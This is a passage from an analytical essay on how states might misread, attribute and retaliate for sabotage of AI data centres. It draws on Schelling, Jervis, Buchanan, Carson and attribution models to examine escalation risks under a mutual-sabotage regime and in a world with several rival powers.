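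They may be right to raise their estimate, because a rival has more reason to attack during a crisis. But accidents may also become more likely, since a company in a hurry runs its equipment harder and puts off maintenance. If the accident rate doubled to 10%, the chance of sabotage would fall back to 50%. Even if the rate stayed at 5% a month, a long crisis would probably include an accident. In a country with ten such sites, the chance of at least one accidental failure would be about 40% in a single month and 79% over three months.

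Only strong forensic evidence could reverse the conclusion. A probability of 67% means odds of two to one in favour of sabotage. Investigators would need evidence twice as likely after an accident as after sabotage to make the odds even, and evidence ten times as likely to restore the peacetime figure of 17%. The table gives invented examples.

| What investigators find | Relative likelihood | Chance of sabotage, calm | Chance of sabotage, crisis |
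|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Equal | 17% | 67% |
| A worn part, which a saboteur could have imitated | 1.5 times as likely after an accident | 12% | 57% |
| The same part failing at sites nobody would attack | 10 times as likely after an accident | 2% | 17% |
| A foreign intruder in the site's network | 2.5 times as likely after sabotage | 33% | 83% |

Finding a worn part barely helps to rule out sabotage, because covert saboteurs try to leave faults that look ordinary. Evidence that they could not have faked may take weeks to collect, and the Cato Institute notes that the source and consequences of a cyberattack are often unclear at first. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which foreign hackers are already inside the network at 40% of sites that fail by accident and at every site that fails through sabotage. Finding the hackers raises the suspicion of sabotage even if they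 came only to read files.

Leaders also have to decide how much evidence to demand before acting on a warning of attack. Schelling (1980), an economist's study of conflict and bargaining, describes a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Unless the system improves, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. A state that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly accept more false alarms. Its rival is then more likely to be attacked by mistake and has reason to lower its own standard of evidence, which leaves both worse off. Schelling finds that if the two states are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical warning systems, both would prefer to have none.

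A state should have more time to respond to suspected sabotage of an AI facility than to a radar warning of incoming missiles. It can normally wait a month for the engineers' report without losing the missiles or hackers it would use to retaliate, so most of the pressure to respond quickly is political.

MAIM's supporters think openness about sabotage would reduce misreading. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make their readiness to sabotage dangerous AI projects common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes an attack for the start of something larger. That could help after a real attack, but it would make accidents harder to recognise. If an announced policy of sabotage raised the victim's peacetime estimate of the chance of sabotage from 1% to 5% a month, half of all failures would look like the rival's work. This problem is hard to avoid because, as *Against racing to AGI*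 (2025) points out, MAIM works only if states believe their projects run a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation.

### Spying or preparing to attack

Hackers in a training site's network may be stealing information or preparing to damage the site. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) argues that two states that don't want to harm each other may still break into each other's systems because neither trusts the other.

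A targeted cyberattack needs long preparation. Attackers usually have to enter the network in advance, study it and adapt their code to it, which makes the code hard to use against another target. A state that wants the option of disabling a rival's training site next year must therefore start breaking in now, even if it hopes never to use the option.

States also break into a rival's systems to defend themselves, because they can learn what attacks it is planning. Buchanan cites documents that Edward Snowden leaked, which describe how the US National Security Agency entered computers that Chinese hackers were using for their own intrusions. The agency learned whom the hackers had attacked, whom they planned to attack next and what tools they used.

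The victim has good reason to fear even a defensive intrusion. Buchanan notes that the attacks that wiped data at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does. The intruder's intentions can also change overnight, according to the Modern War Institute's review of Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, so a victim that correctly judges the hackers harmless may be wrong a few days later.

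According to Buchanan, how a victim interprets a network intrusion is likely to depend on how much it trusts the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how threatening it considers intrusions in general. At a frontier training site in the United States or China, all three factors favour the worst interpretation. The site's owner already has trouble telling whether a spy wants to monitor the project or copy it, and must also consider that the spy may be preparing to sabotage it.

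This problem is inherent in MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a regime based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Without agreed inspections, much of this visibility would come from hacking. Each state would then want a permanent presence in the other's training networks and would have to hope that the other regarded this as routine.

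States have hacked each other for decades, and Buchanan accepts that a victim may decide an intrusion is only contingency planning and nothing to worry about. The victim will find that much harder to believe if it discovers the intruder just after its site has failed.

### The security dilemma and the spiral model

Buchanan's argument applies an older idea, the security dilemma, to computer networks. A state faces this dilemma when the steps it takes to protect itself frighten others into responses that leave it less safe. ISSF's *Roundtable 10 6* traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s, and adds that the danger is greatest when technology seems to favour attack. Jervis also stressed that the dilemma is worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions apply to AI facilities, because they are easier to hit than to protect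 and the same model may help a state defend its own networks or break into someone else's.

Jervis's spiral model explains why the parties don't notice the misunderstanding and stop. Each government knows that its own intentions are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival responds with preparations, the government sees no innocent explanation and concludes that the rival is hostile. It then takes further precautions, which its rival misreads in the same way.

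For example, suppose neither the United States nor China wants a fight. The United States might put guards and air defences around a large training site because it fears sabotage. Chinese officials could take this as a sign that a commercial project is becoming a military one and order their hackers to find a way in. When the Americans discover the hackers, they move the most sensitive research to a secret site. China now knows less about the research and has more reason to fear it.

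Purely defensive measures can start such a spiral. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares hardening data centres to building missile defences during the Cold War. Those defences threatened to upset deterrence, and the superpowers limited them by treaty in 1972. The paper adds that even rumours of hardening could cause alarm.

Governments can also struggle to see how frightening they look to others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses foreign governments' fear that the United States would use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their countries' survival. An American official who sees American AI development as protection against China may dismiss that fear as propaganda. Washington can also offer little proof that the fear is unfounded, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and, as Rendall and colleagues argue, existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise.

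Jervis contrasted the spiral model, in which rivalry grows out of misunderstanding, with a deterrence model, in which the rival really does want to expand and takes restraint for weakness. Britain faced the second situation in the 1930s. The two models call for opposite policies. Reassurance can end a spiral but encourages an aggressor, while threats feed a spiral but can stop an aggressor. A state that sees a rival put a new air-defence battery beside a data centre can't tell from that alone which model applies.

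### A limited strike or the start of a war

A victim that correctly concludes its rival disabled the site on purpose still has to judge whether the attack is over. A state might disable a data centre to slow research, or to weaken the other side's forces just before a larger attack. Clancy and Naugle think it plausible that states will target the data centres that train and run military AI, and they point to the lists of airfields and missile silos that Cold War planners kept. In the first few hours, an attack on such a centre could look the same whichever purpose it served.

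In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational parties could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. His later book illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other, perhaps in self-defence, is about to shoot.

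In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20% for both, a state can expect 0.64 from waiting and 0.4 from attacking, so it waits. If the chance is 80% for both, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

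In general, a state waits as long as the chance of an unprovoked attack by its rival is below 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise. Here the limit is 50%. Below it, the two sides' fears do not add to each other, because each can see that the other has no reason to strike first. War becomes certain if the chance of an unprovoked attack by even one side exceeds the limit, because its rival will strike in self-defence and, knowing this, it will strike too.

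In the version of the story where people shoot from nervousness, the risk of attack builds up gradually. Suppose each side starts with a 2% chance of attacking and adds half a percentage point for every point it sees in the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 4%. If each side adds 0.9 of a point instead, both settle at 20%, and if each adds a full point or more, they never settle. Schelling finds similar behaviour among rational governments with imperfect warning systems, so the build-up does not require anyone to panic.

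How well this fits AI facilities depends on what a first strike would achieve. Schelling argues that a balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Destroying a data centre does not disarm a nuclear power, whose missiles are elsewhere, so the advantage of surprise is usually small and the limit is high. Exposed data centres should therefore be less destabilising than exposed missiles. But the limit would fall if armed forces came to rely on a few sites to direct their operations. If h rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a 10% chance of an unprovoked attack would be enough to make a state strike.

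Cyberattacks can create a similar pressure on a smaller scale. Hackers who have spent a year getting into a training site lose that work if the owner finds and removes them. The owner is likely to search harder in a crisis, so the hackers' government has to use the access soon or risk losing it.

Hidden intrusions can also make leaders overconfident. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, so both sides might expect to win. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI-enabled hostile acts short of open fighting could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps.

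### What was hit, and how much it cost

The victim's response also depends on how it sees the site. If it sees the site as a company's property, it can demand compensation. If it sees the attack as an assault on its economy, it may impose sanctions, and if it sees the site as part of its armed forces, it may consider the attack an act of war. The same site can fit all three descriptions. Clancy and Naugle also expect some operations to target particular civilian industries, such as materials or biochemistry, where AI is speeding up research.

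Generous and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be and whether AI companies and scientists become lawful targets when their systems support a war. They expect a state's red lines to depend on how much its forces rely on AI, but a rival may have no good way of knowing the extent of that reliance.

Each side may also measure the damage differently. An attacker relying on satellite images might see only a burnt roof, while the victim counts ruined chips, lost research and customers who have left. If the attackers tampered with a model, the victim may need months to find out what they changed, and until then it may assume the worst. Leaders who believe they are racing for dominance will care most about lost time, and may fear that a six-month delay the attacker considers mild could lose them the race.

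Even a capable government would struggle to make all five judgements correctly. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, though, since leaders who already expect war will tend to read every uncertain fact the same way. Some errors would also make the government respond too little rather than too much.

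### Answering in kind

A government that decides to retaliate may well look for a similar target. If a rival has disabled one of its data centres, disabling one of the rival's looks proportionate to the public and to foreign governments. It also satisfies demands for a response and gives both sides an obvious place to stop. Leaders have a further reason to match the attack, since they may look weak if they do less or like the aggressor if they do more.

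Similar targets can matter much more to one state than to another. Suppose state A has 1,000 megawatts of AI capacity and state B has 200. A destroys a 100-megawatt site in B, and B destroys a 100-megawatt site in A. B has lost half its capacity and A a tenth. To make A lose the same share, B would have to destroy 500 megawatts, which A would consider a fivefold escalation. Both states accept the principle of equal damage, but A measures damage in megawatts and B as a share of total capacity. The United States and China also have unequal amounts of compute.

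The victim of an attack may have no equal target to hit in return, because the attacker has no frontier training site or has put it deep underground. The victim must then choose something else, such as a power station or a naval base, and the two sides have no agreed way of comparing it with a data centre. Theft causes a similar problem, because a leading state that loses a model to a weaker rival may find nothing worth stealing in return.

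Retaliating by the same method can be just as difficult. By Buchanan's account, a state can't answer a cyberattack on a training site with an equally precise one unless it has already spent months inside the attacker's network. Otherwise, a missile may be faster. A government that wants to be able to respond mildly therefore has a reason to break into its rival's data centres in peacetime, which alarms the rival.

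Even when suitable targets exist, retaliation in kind can escalate if attacker and victim value the same damage differently. Suppose each victim values its loss 25% higher than the attacker does and tries to inflict equal damage in return. An attack that the first state values at 10 brings a reply of 12.5, which the first state counts as 15.6 and returns in full. The tenth reply is more than nine times the size of the original attack, although both sides were only trying to get even. If each side returned 80% of the damage it counted, the exchange would stay level, and with anything less it would die down. Retaliation in kind can therefore work if governments are willing to do slightly less damage than they think they suffered, but their publics may not let them.

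### Keeping an attack quiet

States often say nothing about what they discover, though the arguments so far assume that they respond openly. In *Secret Wars*, a study of covert military intervention, Carson argues that secrecy helps rivals keep wars limited. If the public does not know about an attack, leaders face less pressure to avenge it. A state that hides its involvement also signals to its rival that it wants to avoid a bigger war.

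Carson's best-known case is the Korean War. The Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air war and operate anti-aircraft defences, according to *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020). Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 aircraft. American intelligence soon found out, but Washington kept the secret, and it stayed hidden for about half a century, according to the national security publication Lawfare. Because of this secrecy, neither nuclear power had to justify to its public why it had not declared war, even though they were killing each other's airmen.

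This pattern also appeared outside Korea. John Schuessler, one of the reviewers, reports that Carson's theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, in wars from Spain to Afghanistan. In his reply to the reviewers, Carson adds that when Iran and the United States more recently responded covertly to each other's provocations, observers took it as a sign that both countries wanted to calm things down.

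AI sabotage seems well suited to this kind of restraint because it can look like an accident. This resemblance makes false accusations more likely, but it also gives a government that has discovered sabotage an easy way to avoid accusing anyone. The government can announce that the cooling system failed, and most people will believe it.

However, Carson's cases are interventions in other people's wars. Schuessler argues that the major powers could accept losing those wars, and that the same restraint would not apply to a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, where the stakes are much higher. For leaders who think superintelligence would decide their country's future, an AI project could matter at least as much as Taiwan. Leaders who don't believe this may find it easy to ignore some sabotage. Secrecy is therefore least reliable in the situation MAIM's supporters have in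 mind.

Scale is another limit on secrecy. Dan Reiter, also writing in the roundtable, notes that China could not have rescued North Korea with a force small enough to hide. An attack that sets back a large AI programme by years may likewise be too big to hide. An attacker could not disguise a missile strike as a cooling fault, for example.

Many people would also know about the attack. Soviet pilots and American intelligence officers worked for their governments, but a data centre has private owners, and its customers notice when it stops working. Jessica Weeks, the third reviewer, warns that democratic leaders who conceal an intervention risk looking passive, and that if the story leaks, voters may feel their leaders have subverted democratic checks. An American president who hid an attack on a large company would run both risks. Carson suggests that closed briefings for legislators can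 help, because they show hawks that the president is doing more than the public can see. Such briefings might satisfy a congressional committee, but they probably wouldn't satisfy the company's shareholders.

The secrecy Carson describes hides an attack from the public, but the rival government almost always finds out. Sabotage hidden well enough to fool the rival too would prevent retaliation for as long as the deception lasted. But it would deter nobody, because a government that blames the damage on faulty parts has no reason to change its AI policy.

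Habitual secrecy also makes it harder for an innocent state to clear its name. If a training site fails during a crisis, the rival will deny responsibility whether or not it is guilty, so the denial doesn't change the victim's 67% estimate that the rival caused the failure.

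## Theory: why more than two parties could mean more flashpoints

A state with one rival knows whom to watch, threaten and blame, but a state with four has to work this out for each of them while they also watch and threaten one another. Extra parties could increase the danger by creating more pairs that can quarrel, more governments that might attack a given AI project and more suspects after an attack. Outsiders can also start a fight between two others, get drawn into one, or misread a threat meant for someone else. Some of these effects can lower the risk instead, and simple arithmetic often shows when.

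### More pairs of rivals

A group of n parties contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two parties form one pair, three form three pairs and five form ten pairs. Suppose each pair has an independent 2% chance each year of a serious incident over an AI facility. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then 2% with two parties, about 6% with three and about 18% with five.

Only hostile pairs of parties should count as possible flashpoints. Canada and the United States, for example, could both build enormous data centres without either considering bombing the other's. If five parties split into a camp of two and a camp of three, six of the ten pairs are hostile. If four of the five are friends who share one enemy, four pairs are hostile. A newcomer on good terms with everyone adds no hostile pairs.

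Each pair may also become less dangerous as the number of pairs grows. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) argues that a government has limited attention for the outside world. It can give all of it to a single rival, but only half to each of two or a quarter to each of four. If governments drift towards war only with rivals who take up a large enough share of their attention, fewer pairs will reach that point in a system with many powers.

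Whether this outweighs the growing number of pairs depends on how danger varies with attention. The table sets the danger with two parties at 1 and assumes that every government divides its attention equally.

| Parties | Pairs | Total danger if attention makes no difference | If danger is proportional to one side's attention | If danger is proportional to both sides' attention, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
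| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

The last column suits an arms race, in which each side must keep responding to the other. The column before it suits sabotage better, because one state can plan and carry out an attack while the victim's attention is elsewhere. Intelligence agencies also have more attention to give than presidents do, because they can assign a separate team to each rival. Deutsch and Singer's argument therefore gives a stronger reason to expect fewer arms races in a crowded system than to expect fewer attacks on data centres.

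### More governments that might attack

Under MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage, a developer has to satisfy its most nervous rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a state can expect to lose its AI project if "any" rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance each year of reaching that belief. With four rivals who judge independently, the annual chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, even if the developer does nothing differently.

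In practice the rivals' judgements would be correlated, because they follow the same news and look at similar satellite images. If all four always agreed, the risk would stay at 5%, but partial correlation is more likely. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nothing alarming happens and each rival has a 1% chance of finding the project intolerable. In the tenth year the developer announces a breakthrough, and the chance rises to 41%. Each rival's average is still 5%, but the average yearly chance that at least one of the four finds the project intolerable is about 12%.

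Correlation also makes simultaneous attacks more likely. The chance that two or more rivals find the project intolerable in the same year is 1.4% if they judge independently and about 5.5% in the mixed case. A victim of two attacks in one week could easily take them for a coordinated assault, even if neither attacker knew about the other.

Rivals that find a project intolerable may still not attack it. They all benefit if somebody stops the project, but only the attacker suffers the retaliation, so each would prefer that another rival attacked. In the earlier example, an attack averts an expected loss of 20 and brings expected retaliation of 15, so a lone rival attacks and gains 5 on net. Now suppose there are two such rivals, they cannot coordinate, and a second attack would achieve nothing extra. If each attacks with a probability of 25%, the other can expect to gain 0.25 × 20 = 5 by waiting,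 the same as by attacking, so neither has a reason to change its plan. The chance that anyone attacks falls from 100% to 44%. With four rivals, each attacks with a probability of about 9%, and the chance of any attack falls to 32%.

This result depends on the rivals being alike. If everyone knows that one state is more frightened than the rest, or has less to fear from retaliation, the others can leave the attack to that state, and the developer is no safer than before. Adding rivals therefore makes it more likely that at least one wants to stop the project, but does not always make an attack more likely.

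*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes limiting the number of dangerous parties by keeping AI chips away from smugglers and rogue regimes, because MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, relies on rational decision-makers. Such controls do little to stop states like Iran, which can attack AI facilities without having advanced AI.

### More suspects

If a state knows it was attacked and only one rival could have done it, it knows who the attacker was. A state with several possible attackers has to rely on evidence. Suppose it initially suspects each rival equally, and the evidence is three times as likely if the culprit did it as if any other suspect did. With two suspects, the victim can be 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, confident that it has identified the culprit. With four, it can be only 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%, confident. To reach 75% with four suspects, it would need evidence nine times as likely if the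 culprit did it as if any other suspect did.

Prior suspicion can matter more than the evidence. Suppose the victim starts out 70% sure that any attack will come from state A and gives states B, C and D 10% each. B attacks, and the evidence is three times as likely if B did it as if any other suspect did. The victim now puts the chance that B did it at 25% and the chance that A did at 58%. It will probably blame A, and B may have expected this when it attacked.

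The list of suspects for a particular attack may still be short. It is usually clear where a missile came from, and few states could hack deep into a well-guarded training site. Having more rivals complicates attribution most when many of them could have carried out the attack, as with an ordinary network intrusion or a small drone launched from nearby.

### How one state's attacks embolden others

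Uncertainty about the culprit also changes how potential attackers behave. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several potential attackers and cannot be sure which one attacked.

At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for everything its investigators can learn, such as which systems the attack hit, which servers it came from and how the attackers wrote their code. One possible signal is that nothing seems to have happened. Finally, the defender decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

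An attacker loses 1 if it suffers retaliation, and a successful attack brings it a gain that only the attacker knows. It attacks if the gain is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. For example, if attacking raises that chance from 10% to 50%, it attacks only if the gain is above 0.4. The defender gains y by punishing a suspect but loses 1 if the suspect is innocent, so it retaliates only if it believes the suspect is guilty with a probability of at least 1 − y. With y = 0.3, it needs to be at least 70% sure.

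Suppose attackers A and B are equally likely to strike, and after an attack the defender receives a signal that is three times as likely if B did it as if A did. The defender is 75% sure of B's guilt and retaliates. Now suppose A becomes twice as likely to strike. The same signal makes the defender only 60% sure of B's guilt (3/(3 + 2)), so it does not retaliate. B can now attack more safely without cooperating with A, even though neither B's abilities nor the defender's investigators have changed.

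Baliga and colleagues show that this holds generally in their model. If any attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before, and usually more. The increase is limited because the defender's suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to each other. If B also doubled its attacks, the defender would be 75% sure again and would resume retaliating. The model therefore has a single equilibrium, in which both attack more than they did at the start.

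A quiet rival can therefore be more dangerous than it looks, because it could attack without being punished if the defender assumed that every attack came from the most aggressive state. Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 US military cyber strategy for concentrating on Russia and China. They argue that neglecting other states encourages them to attack, which gives Russia and China more cover.

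The model does not directly compare a world of two powers with a world of five. But a new party can be treated as an attacker that has only now begun to strike, which by the same logic gives every existing attacker some extra cover. The model also assumes that no attacker gains or loses from another's attack, which fits AI projects badly. A state that sabotages the leading AI project helps all of that project's rivals, and some of them may then decide they don't need to attack.

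### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

Baliga and colleagues describe three possible kinds of mistake and illustrate each with a real case. In a false alarm, the defender sees an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong party.

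Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in the model, because the defender can take each remaining alarm more seriously. Detecting more attacks also helps, provided the defender can identify who carried out the newly detected ones. But missing an attack can be better than detecting it and being unable to identify the attacker, because an unexplained attack makes every suspect look a little less guilty the next time similar evidence turns up.

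Better detection can therefore backfire, as Baliga and colleagues show with a hypothetical case in which Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran. Each has an opportunity a third of the time, and Iran retaliates against a country only if it is more than 75% sure that country attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks but correctly links the rest to Israel. Iran is 76% sure when a signal points to Israel and certain when one points to Saudi Arabia, so it retaliates in both cases. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia 50%, so the chance of an attack in each round is about 43%.

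Now Iran improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. A Saudi-looking signal no longer proves that Saudi Arabia attacked, so Iran stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, which makes Iran less sure about Israeli-looking signals too. Iran stops retaliating after those as well, and Israel begins to do the same as Saudi Arabia. The chance of an attack rises to 67% despite the better sensors.

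Seeking too much certainty can also backfire, even with one attacker. Suppose American investigators learn that only North Korean hackers use a certain piece of code. Finding it after a suspected attack makes them certain North Korea was responsible, but not finding it counts as evidence of a false alarm. In the worked example, the United States then retaliates after one-third of ambiguous signals instead of two-thirds, and North Korea attacks at 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%.

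These results suggest that the owner of an AI facility would benefit from learning how its own equipment fails, because that reduces false alarms. Adding sensors that detect tampering but don't help trace it could leave the owner worse off. But the examples assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's investigators are, and a government can keep some of its abilities secret.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), written for policymakers, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. Baliga and colleagues' formal results support this if the defender can commit to the policy in advance. As threats of retaliation deter more real attacks, a larger share of the remaining ambiguous signals are false alarms, so a government that retaliated after every one would increasingly punish the innocent.

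In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender is tempted to use the mild option when it would otherwise have used the strong one. However, a government that reserves missiles for its response may face fewer attacks but a much worse war when it responds to one wrongly.

In the basic model, a falsely accused state never retaliates. Baliga and colleagues suggest how it might. B attacks A, A blames C and strikes it, and C then strikes A, so a conflict between two states has spread to a third. But if C cannot tell who struck it, it may do nothing, which would contain the conflict. They offer this as a question for later research. Confusion would probably contain the conflict only if the attacks were covert, since C could easily trace a missile attack.

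### Third parties that start a conflict or get drawn in

A catalytic conflict is one that a third party sets off between two others, deliberately or by accident. An AI race could give a state a motive to start one, because if the two leaders destroyed each other's data centres, the state in third place would move up without building more capacity itself.

The obvious method is a false flag, an attack disguised as someone else's. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and used North Korean internet addresses to deflect suspicion. According to Baliga and colleagues, states are most attractive to imitate when they attack often, their attacks are easy to detect and identify, and their methods are easy to copy. Evidence against such a state is especially believable.

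A state is easier to frame if it already has a reputation for such attacks. Suppose the victim judges the forged evidence to be three times as likely if the framed state is guilty as if it is innocent. If the victim starts with four equally likely suspects, the forgery raises its estimate that the framed state is guilty from 25% to 50%, which may not be enough for it to retaliate. If the victim already considered that state 70% likely to be behind any attack, the same forgery raises its estimate to 87.5%.

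However, victims know that an attack may be a false flag, which can make them more cautious about retaliating. Baliga and colleagues think this is a key reason the United States has been so reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks that appear to come from China. Hackers elsewhere have an incentive to work through Chinese computers, and real Chinese attackers can point this out when they deny responsibility. It is also easier to escape blame with a false flag than to start a war with one, because escaping blame only requires creating doubt, while starting a war requires convincing the victim that somebody else is guilty.

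A third party can also bring two states closer to conflict by accident. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Department of Defense discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq. The government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. No fighting followed, but the hackers had brought suspicion on Iraq without wanting a crisis or having the resources of a state.

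Allies can draw a state into a conflict openly. In the 1984 statistical study *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman argues that allies are most dangerous when a great power depends on them. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded and had only one European ally, Austria-Hungary, so Germany promised to support it in its quarrel with Serbia and was soon fighting most of Europe. In 1956 the United States could defend itself without Britain and France, and it forced them to back down after they seized the Suez Canal.

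By this reasoning, dependence on foreign chips and foreign sites makes a great power easier to drag into a war. American AI companies could not easily do without Taiwan's chip plants, even though the United States can defend itself without Taiwan's army. Countries that host American data centres may gain similar leverage over Washington. When Iran struck American-owned data centres in the Gulf, both the American and host governments had reason to respond. Their interests can differ, since a host within range of the attacker's drones has more to fear from further fighting than the United States does.

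Smaller wars can draw in the great powers even when nobody aims at an AI facility. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers on AI and war have concentrated too heavily on direct confrontation between the great powers. Their August 2026 paper breaks the most direct route from a smaller war to a great-power war into a chain:

rate of smaller wars × share that draw great powers in on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − rate of successful de-escalation)

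They assess these factors in words and do not calculate the result. For illustration, suppose there are 60 smaller conflicts a year. That is close to the 61 involving at least one state that they report for 2024, the most since records began in 1946. If 10% draw in great powers, 5% of those start to escalate and diplomats calm 90% of the escalating ones, there would be 60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.03 great-power wars a year, or about one every 33 years. If diplomats calm only 80%, the risk doubles, because the share they fail to calm rises from 10% to 20%.

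No proxy war during the Cold War turned into a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to direct communication, hours in which to decide, nuclear red lines that both sides recognised, and the distance between the superpowers and the forces they backed. They think AI could weaken these safeguards, because autonomous weapons and faster decisions could remove some of that time and distance. The cases they consider risky include India and Pakistan, which now have opposing great-power backers, and Sudan, where six outside states are involved.

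They call it only "somewhat likely" that this route increases the risk of great-power war, and they stress that they estimate the direction of effects, not their size. Because they do not estimate the risk of a direct great-power war, they also cannot say whether smaller wars matter nearly as much. Their argument assumes that smaller states and armed groups will obtain capable AI. Attacking a data centre does not require capable AI, so the danger from smaller states is more immediate there than in most of the cases they study.

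### Signals that reach the wrong rival

A state with several rivals cannot easily threaten one of them without the others noticing. If the United States announces, with China in mind, that it is ready to sabotage dangerous AI projects, Russia may conclude that its own data centres are targets too. New air defences around a training site could also alarm a third state, which cannot tell whose attack the owner expects.

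*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments agree on what each step of escalation means, from espionage to missile strikes. Two parties need only one shared understanding, but five parties form ten pairs, and the same act could mean different things in each. Two states that have hacked each other for years may treat an intrusion as routine, while a third state experiencing its first intrusion may treat it as preparation for war.

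The nuclear rivalry between the United States, Russia and China raises a similar problem that is easier to put in numbers. Suppose each of three states wants as many weapons as the other two combined, in case they join forces. If each starts with 100, each needs 200. Once all three have 200, each needs 400, and no number above zero ever satisfies them all. Each may sincerely call its build-up defensive, but a force large enough to match two rivals will seem to each of them far larger than defence requires. The race can stop if each state is content with enough weapons to retaliate after an attack by both of the others, because it then doesn't need to match their combined total.

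Preparations for sabotage could create the same impression. A state that breaks into enough networks to stop two rivals' AI projects at once has more access than it needs to stop either one. If either rival discovers all the intrusions, it may think they are all aimed at its own project.

Restraint can also be misread. If Washington ignores a limited Chinese cyberattack to calm a crisis, Iran may conclude that the United States tolerates such attacks. A private promise to one rival can look like a deal at another's expense. Secrecy helped Washington and Moscow contain the Korean War, but it is harder to maintain among several parties, because a third government that discovered an act of sabotage might publish the evidence to embarrass the attacker or provoke the victim.

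### Whether two parties are steadier than many

Political scientists have debated since the 1960s whether a bipolar world, with two dominant powers, is more peaceful than a multipolar one. One of Deutsch and Singer's arguments for multipolarity was that more parties produce more mixed relationships. Every conflict in a bipolar world sets the same two sides against each other, whereas an opponent on one issue in a multipolar world may be an ally on the next, which makes lasting hatred less likely.

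They define a system as stable if no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive and large-scale war does not occur. A world with frequent small attacks on data centres could count as stable under this definition, as long as the attacks stayed small. They also expected multipolar systems to break down eventually, though more slowly than tightly divided bipolar ones.

Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view in 1964. In Wayman's summary, Waltz argued that the two Cold War superpowers deterred each other because each could strike back after a nuclear attack, and that both were strong enough to restrain reckless allies. Waltz accepted that more parties would divide a government's attention, but thought this would lead it to misjudge its rivals. Waltz (2000) added that uncertainty about states' relative capabilities multiplies as the number of states grows, and that the strength and unity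 of coalitions are hard to estimate. This concern applies to AI, where one laboratory's progress is already hard to judge from outside.

Wayman thinks both sides were partly right because they meant different things by bipolarity. Bipolarity of power means that two states are much stronger than the rest, while bipolarity of alignment means that states form two hostile camps with hardly any in between. One can occur without the other. In the Second World War, power was spread among several states, but nearly all of them belonged to one of two coalitions. By the early 1970s, the two superpowers still dominated, but the camps around them had loosened.

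Using data on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, Wayman found that wars in both centuries tended to be smaller when two states held most of the power. In the twentieth century, war was more likely when states had formed two tight camps, as Deutsch and Singer's argument would suggest, but the nineteenth-century data did not support this second finding.

These findings are correlations drawn from a small number of international systems. States that expect war tend to look for allies, so two tight camps may be a result of approaching war as well as a cause. The most clearly bipolar period in the data is also the nuclear age, so it is hard to tell whether having two dominant powers or nuclear weapons kept the peace after 1945.

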